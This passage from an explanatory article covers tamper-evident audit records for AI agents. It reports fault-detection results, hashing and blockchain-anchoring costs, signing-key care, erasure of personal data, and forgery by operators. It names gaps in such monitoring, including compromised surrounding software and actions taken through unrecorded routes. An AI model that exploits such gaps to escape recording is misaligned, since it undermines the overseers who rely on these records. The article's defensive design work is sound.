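| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The links between inputs and outputs contributed most to finding the faulty step. Without them, the full system's score fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

These results probably overstate how well the design would work in practice. The researchers chose both the planted faults and the record's fields, and a record built to capture particular faults should catch them. The 120 sound runs produced no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Shah and Kathrotia say the design still needs testing on live systems.

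The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the software around the model and that the operator can't rewrite the store. Neither this design nor Aegis has solved the problem of actions taken through unrecorded routes.

### Costs and keys

Hashing adds little time or storage. The full Agent Flight Recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte. Storing the full content takes far more space, especially for agents that work from screenshots, where the same run could need gigabytes. Checks that call another model add time and expense.

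Publishing the roots also costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish them on a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers. At the prices they assumed, protecting 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of recent events without outside protection. Batches of 10 would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

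Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that with a blockchain, the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. But the shop and E's company already have a business relationship, so they could name a transparency log or a timestamping service in their contract. The researchers accept that this may be simpler and cheaper in such cases, and they didn't test the alternatives against their own system.

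Signing keys need the same care as payment keys. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an agent that signs its own records to use a key tied to its own identity, never a long-lived shared one. But a sub-agent may exist for two minutes and a dispute over its work may start a year later, so someone has to keep its public key and evidence that the key belonged to it. If a thief copies a private key, every signature made after the theft becomes doubtful. Receipts help because they show which entries existed before the theft.

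### When a customer asks for deletion

An unalterable record conflicts with a customer's right to have personal data erased. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so system designers usually encrypt the personal text, store it elsewhere, and put only its hash in the chain. Destroying the encryption key then makes the text unreadable without affecting the chain.

In the Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, which lets an operator show an auditor three events out of a thousand. But the software calculates those keys from a key for the whole batch, so deleting one event's key does not erase its text while the batch key exists. The batch key comes from a master secret, which the operator also has to deal with. Erasing one customer's text without losing the rest of the batch therefore takes planning.

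A plain hash can also reveal what it was meant to hide. There are few plausible refunds for order 881, so a reader could hash each one and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for sensitive identifiers, which prevent this unless the reader has the key. Even with a keyed hash, an entry in a transparency log shows that some interaction took place at a certain time. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does may depend on the country, how long the operator keeps the record, and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

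### When the recorder and the operator work together

The company that runs the agents can produce a false record from the start, with every signature and hash valid, if it also controls the recorder or cooperates with whoever does. Registering the record promptly with an outside log makes this harder, because the company has to settle on a version before it knows what a later dispute will be about. The company could still delay registration, so someone outside it has to watch for late or missing entries.

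Using several transparency logs guards against one dishonest log operator, but not against a false entry that every operator accepts in good faith. Exposing such an entry requires evidence from someone who gains nothing by supporting it. In the refund example, even if the shop and its recorder agreed that B had ordered £40, the payment system's log and the customer's bank statement would still show £400.
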